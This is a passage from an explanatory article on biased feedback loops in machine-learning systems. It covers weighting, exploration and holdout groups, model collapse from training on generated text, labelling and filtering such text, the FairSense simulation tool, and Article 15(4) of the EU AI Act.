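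Large weights also magnify random variation. If officers find an average of nine incidents in A and one in B, the estimate for A typically varies by about 3 and the estimate for B by about 10. Officers would find nothing in B about 37% of the time, making the estimate zero. If B received only 0.1% of visits, the estimate would still be correct on average, but it would be useless in any single year because it would be zero about 99% of the time and around 1,000 otherwise.

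If a system has zero probability of choosing an option, there is no data on that option to weight, as with an area that officers never visit. For example, a system that always shows three videos in the same order produces no data on the other five possible orders. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that standard weighting methods are substantially biased in such cases.

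Operators often limit the weights as a compromise. If they treat every probability below 5% as 5%, no record has a weight above 20. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) shows that this makes estimates vary less but introduces bias. An area with 1% of visits should have a weight of 100, so a limit of 20 would understate its crime by a factor of five.

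*Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) tested weighting on groups whose chances of entering the data were 90% and 1%. The largest weights were more than 680,000 times the smallest, and even when the weights were based on exactly how the selection worked, the estimate was off by 6.1 percentage points. Stratification, which calculates a separate average for each group and combines them according to the groups' true sizes, was off by less than 0.01 points. The paper recommends switching to stratification if the largest weight is more than 100 times the median. Stratification still needs some records from every group, and those records must be representative of the group.

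### Exploration and holdout groups

An operator can avoid very small probabilities by making some decisions at random, which is called exploration. For example, a lender might approve a random 5% of the applicants its model would refuse, and a recommender might fill one place in ten with a randomly chosen item. The operator sets the probabilities, so it knows the correct weights.

Ana's lender needed about 140 loans to group B to find out whether 74% or 84% of its members would repay. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so it breaks even at its 80% threshold. If the true rate is 74%, as the model estimates, the loans lose $300 each on average, or $42,000. If it is 84%, they earn $28,000, and the lender can then earn about $40,000 from every 200 additional members of group B it approves.

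The trial would also harm some borrowers. At a 74% repayment rate, about 36 of the 140 would default and damage their credit records. The lender could limit the harm by offering smaller loans, or by randomising only among applicants just below the threshold. But small loans may be easier to repay than normal ones, and a trial just below the threshold provides no evidence about people the model scores much lower.

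Spreading the random choices evenly isn't always best. If a site picks among 1,000 videos at random, each appears in only 0.1% of recommendations, and estimates for a system that favours a few of them will be very noisy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compares, in one example, choosing at random from ten promising options with choosing from all of them. With little data, choosing from all of them often gave estimates far too high or too low. The narrower choice provides no information about the other options, though, so an undervalued video could remain hidden.

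A randomised holdout group consists of people whose decisions the model doesn't influence, perhaps for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else measures the model's total effect, including changes in behaviour that a few random recommendations would not reveal. The comparison would also show the hospital whether its radiotherapy policy was causing deaths. The operator can also train on the holdout group's data, since the model hasn't shaped their outcomes.

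A holdout gives less precise estimates for small groups. If a lender with 100,000 borrowers assigns 5% to a holdout, it can measure a 10% default rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. For a minority that makes up 2% of borrowers, the holdout has only 100 people, and the margin of error is about 6 points.

The groups also have to remain separate. In the experiment on X, people who left the algorithmic feed still followed accounts it had led them to, so a holdout of former users would understate the algorithm's effect. Finally, someone in the holdout may get a worse decision than the model would have given. If the model turns out to help patients, the hospital has to decide how long it can justify withholding the model from some of them.

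### Labelling and filtering generated text

For language models, the independent data are human-written text. Hardt analyses a model that retrains on a mixture of this text and the previous model's output. If generated text makes up a share *λ* of each new training set, each round multiplies the model's remaining error by *λ*. Even with 90% generated text, the error halves in about seven rounds.

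Correcting an error takes much longer if the developer keeps all the old generated text. If each round adds 10% human and 90% generated text to a growing archive, halving the error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that accumulating data prevents collapse, because their archive began with good data, while Hardt's begins with data that contain an error. Labeling text as human or generated would let a developer keep the original human text and discard old generated text.

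Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would never change, so the calculation leaves out the chance losses that cause model collapse. In practice, a small share of human text may not be enough to preserve rare subjects.

A developer can label its own model's output by recording that output as the model generates it. Text from other companies' models is harder to identify. A label stored alongside the text is lost when someone copies only the words. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, survives copying, but rewriting or translation can weaken it. The company that runs the model also has to add the watermark. Without a label or a readable watermark, the developer has to rely on a detector that estimates from the writing itself whether a model produced it.

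Filtering generated text out of training data becomes much less effective as generated text becomes more common. Suppose a detector catches 80% of generated documents and wrongly removes 5% of human ones. If half of 1,000 new documents are generated, the filter leaves 100 generated and 475 human documents, so 17% of the remaining documents are generated. If 90% are generated, it leaves 180 generated and 95 human documents, or 65%. The filter will also make the training data less representative if the human documents it removes are mostly by people writing in a second language.

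Labels could help with decisions too. If an employer records which candidates a model recommended and which a recruiter found independently, it can measure how much of its next training set the model influenced.

### Simulating the loop before release

FairSense, the tool that She and colleagues used to simulate predictive policing, lets developers look for feedback loops before they release a system. The developer specifies the design choices, a starting population, and a range of ways people might respond to decisions. FairSense simulates many combinations of these repeatedly, then uses regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate which choices matter most.

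In a lending test with 768 combinations, the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew by 3.2% on average, and by at least 10% in about one combination in six. The lender's approval policy explained 77% of the variation in the results. A policy that maximised the bank's profit kept the gap smaller over time than one that gave creditworthy applicants in both groups an equal chance of approval.

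A loan can hurt a borrower. If repaying adds 8 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 40, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone with less than about an 83% chance of repaying. A policy that approves more people from a lower-scoring group can therefore reduce that group's average score. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a mathematical analysis.

Another test used a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. The average gap between men's and women's scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86%, and the choice between two types of model explained 97% of the variation. A developer could avoid most of this increase by choosing the other type. In the policing test, by contrast, police discovered fewer incidents when they were divided more evenly among districts.

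Testing every combination took 2.3 hours for lending and almost 119 hours for policing. Testing a sample of 33 lending combinations took six minutes and identified mostly the same important factors.

Yining She and colleagues did not check the simulations against real outcomes, which they say would be very difficult and ethically questionable. They compared the simulations with earlier models, but those models may share the same mistaken assumptions. The ranking of factors also depends on the ranges the developer enters. A factor that varies only slightly in the simulation will look unimportant, even if it varies widely in real life. FairSense is therefore better suited to comparing designs and deciding what to monitor than to predicting the size of a future gap.

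### Article 15(4) of the AI Act

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that keep learning will have to reduce the risk of biased feedback loops "as far as possible" and address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The Article doesn't specify which measures count, so a provider could choose weighting, exploration, a holdout group or something weaker.

Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, contrasts Article 15(4) with Article 10, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias, with particular attention to feedback loops. Article 15(4) covers only the outputs of systems that continue to learn. Meding finds it unclear why the Act doesn't regulate discrimination consistently across inputs and outputs.

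Article 10 may matter more for a lender that retrains once a year. Even if Article 15(4) doesn't cover its model, each new training set would have to meet Article 10's requirements, which include identifying gaps in the data and making it sufficiently representative. A loan book without any refused applicants arguably has a gap and isn't representative enough, but a lender that examined only the records it had could easily miss the problem.

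Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to begin this work, and Meding's 2025 analysis still leaves the details to the standards. Meding adds that the standards can't necessarily go beyond the Act's text. If the Act requires tests only on input data, a standard may not be able to require tests on outputs too. Meding also cites a warning that fairness standards could create a false sense of safety.

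Deman, in a student thesis, criticises "as far as possible" as too vague and notes that no court has yet clarified Article 15's requirements. Deman also argues that the Act mainly tries to prevent bias before release and leaves a gap in addressing bias that emerges in use. The wording of Article 15(4) may even encourage providers to retrain a system at intervals instead of letting it learn continuously. That could take the system outside the Article even though its decisions would still shape its training data.
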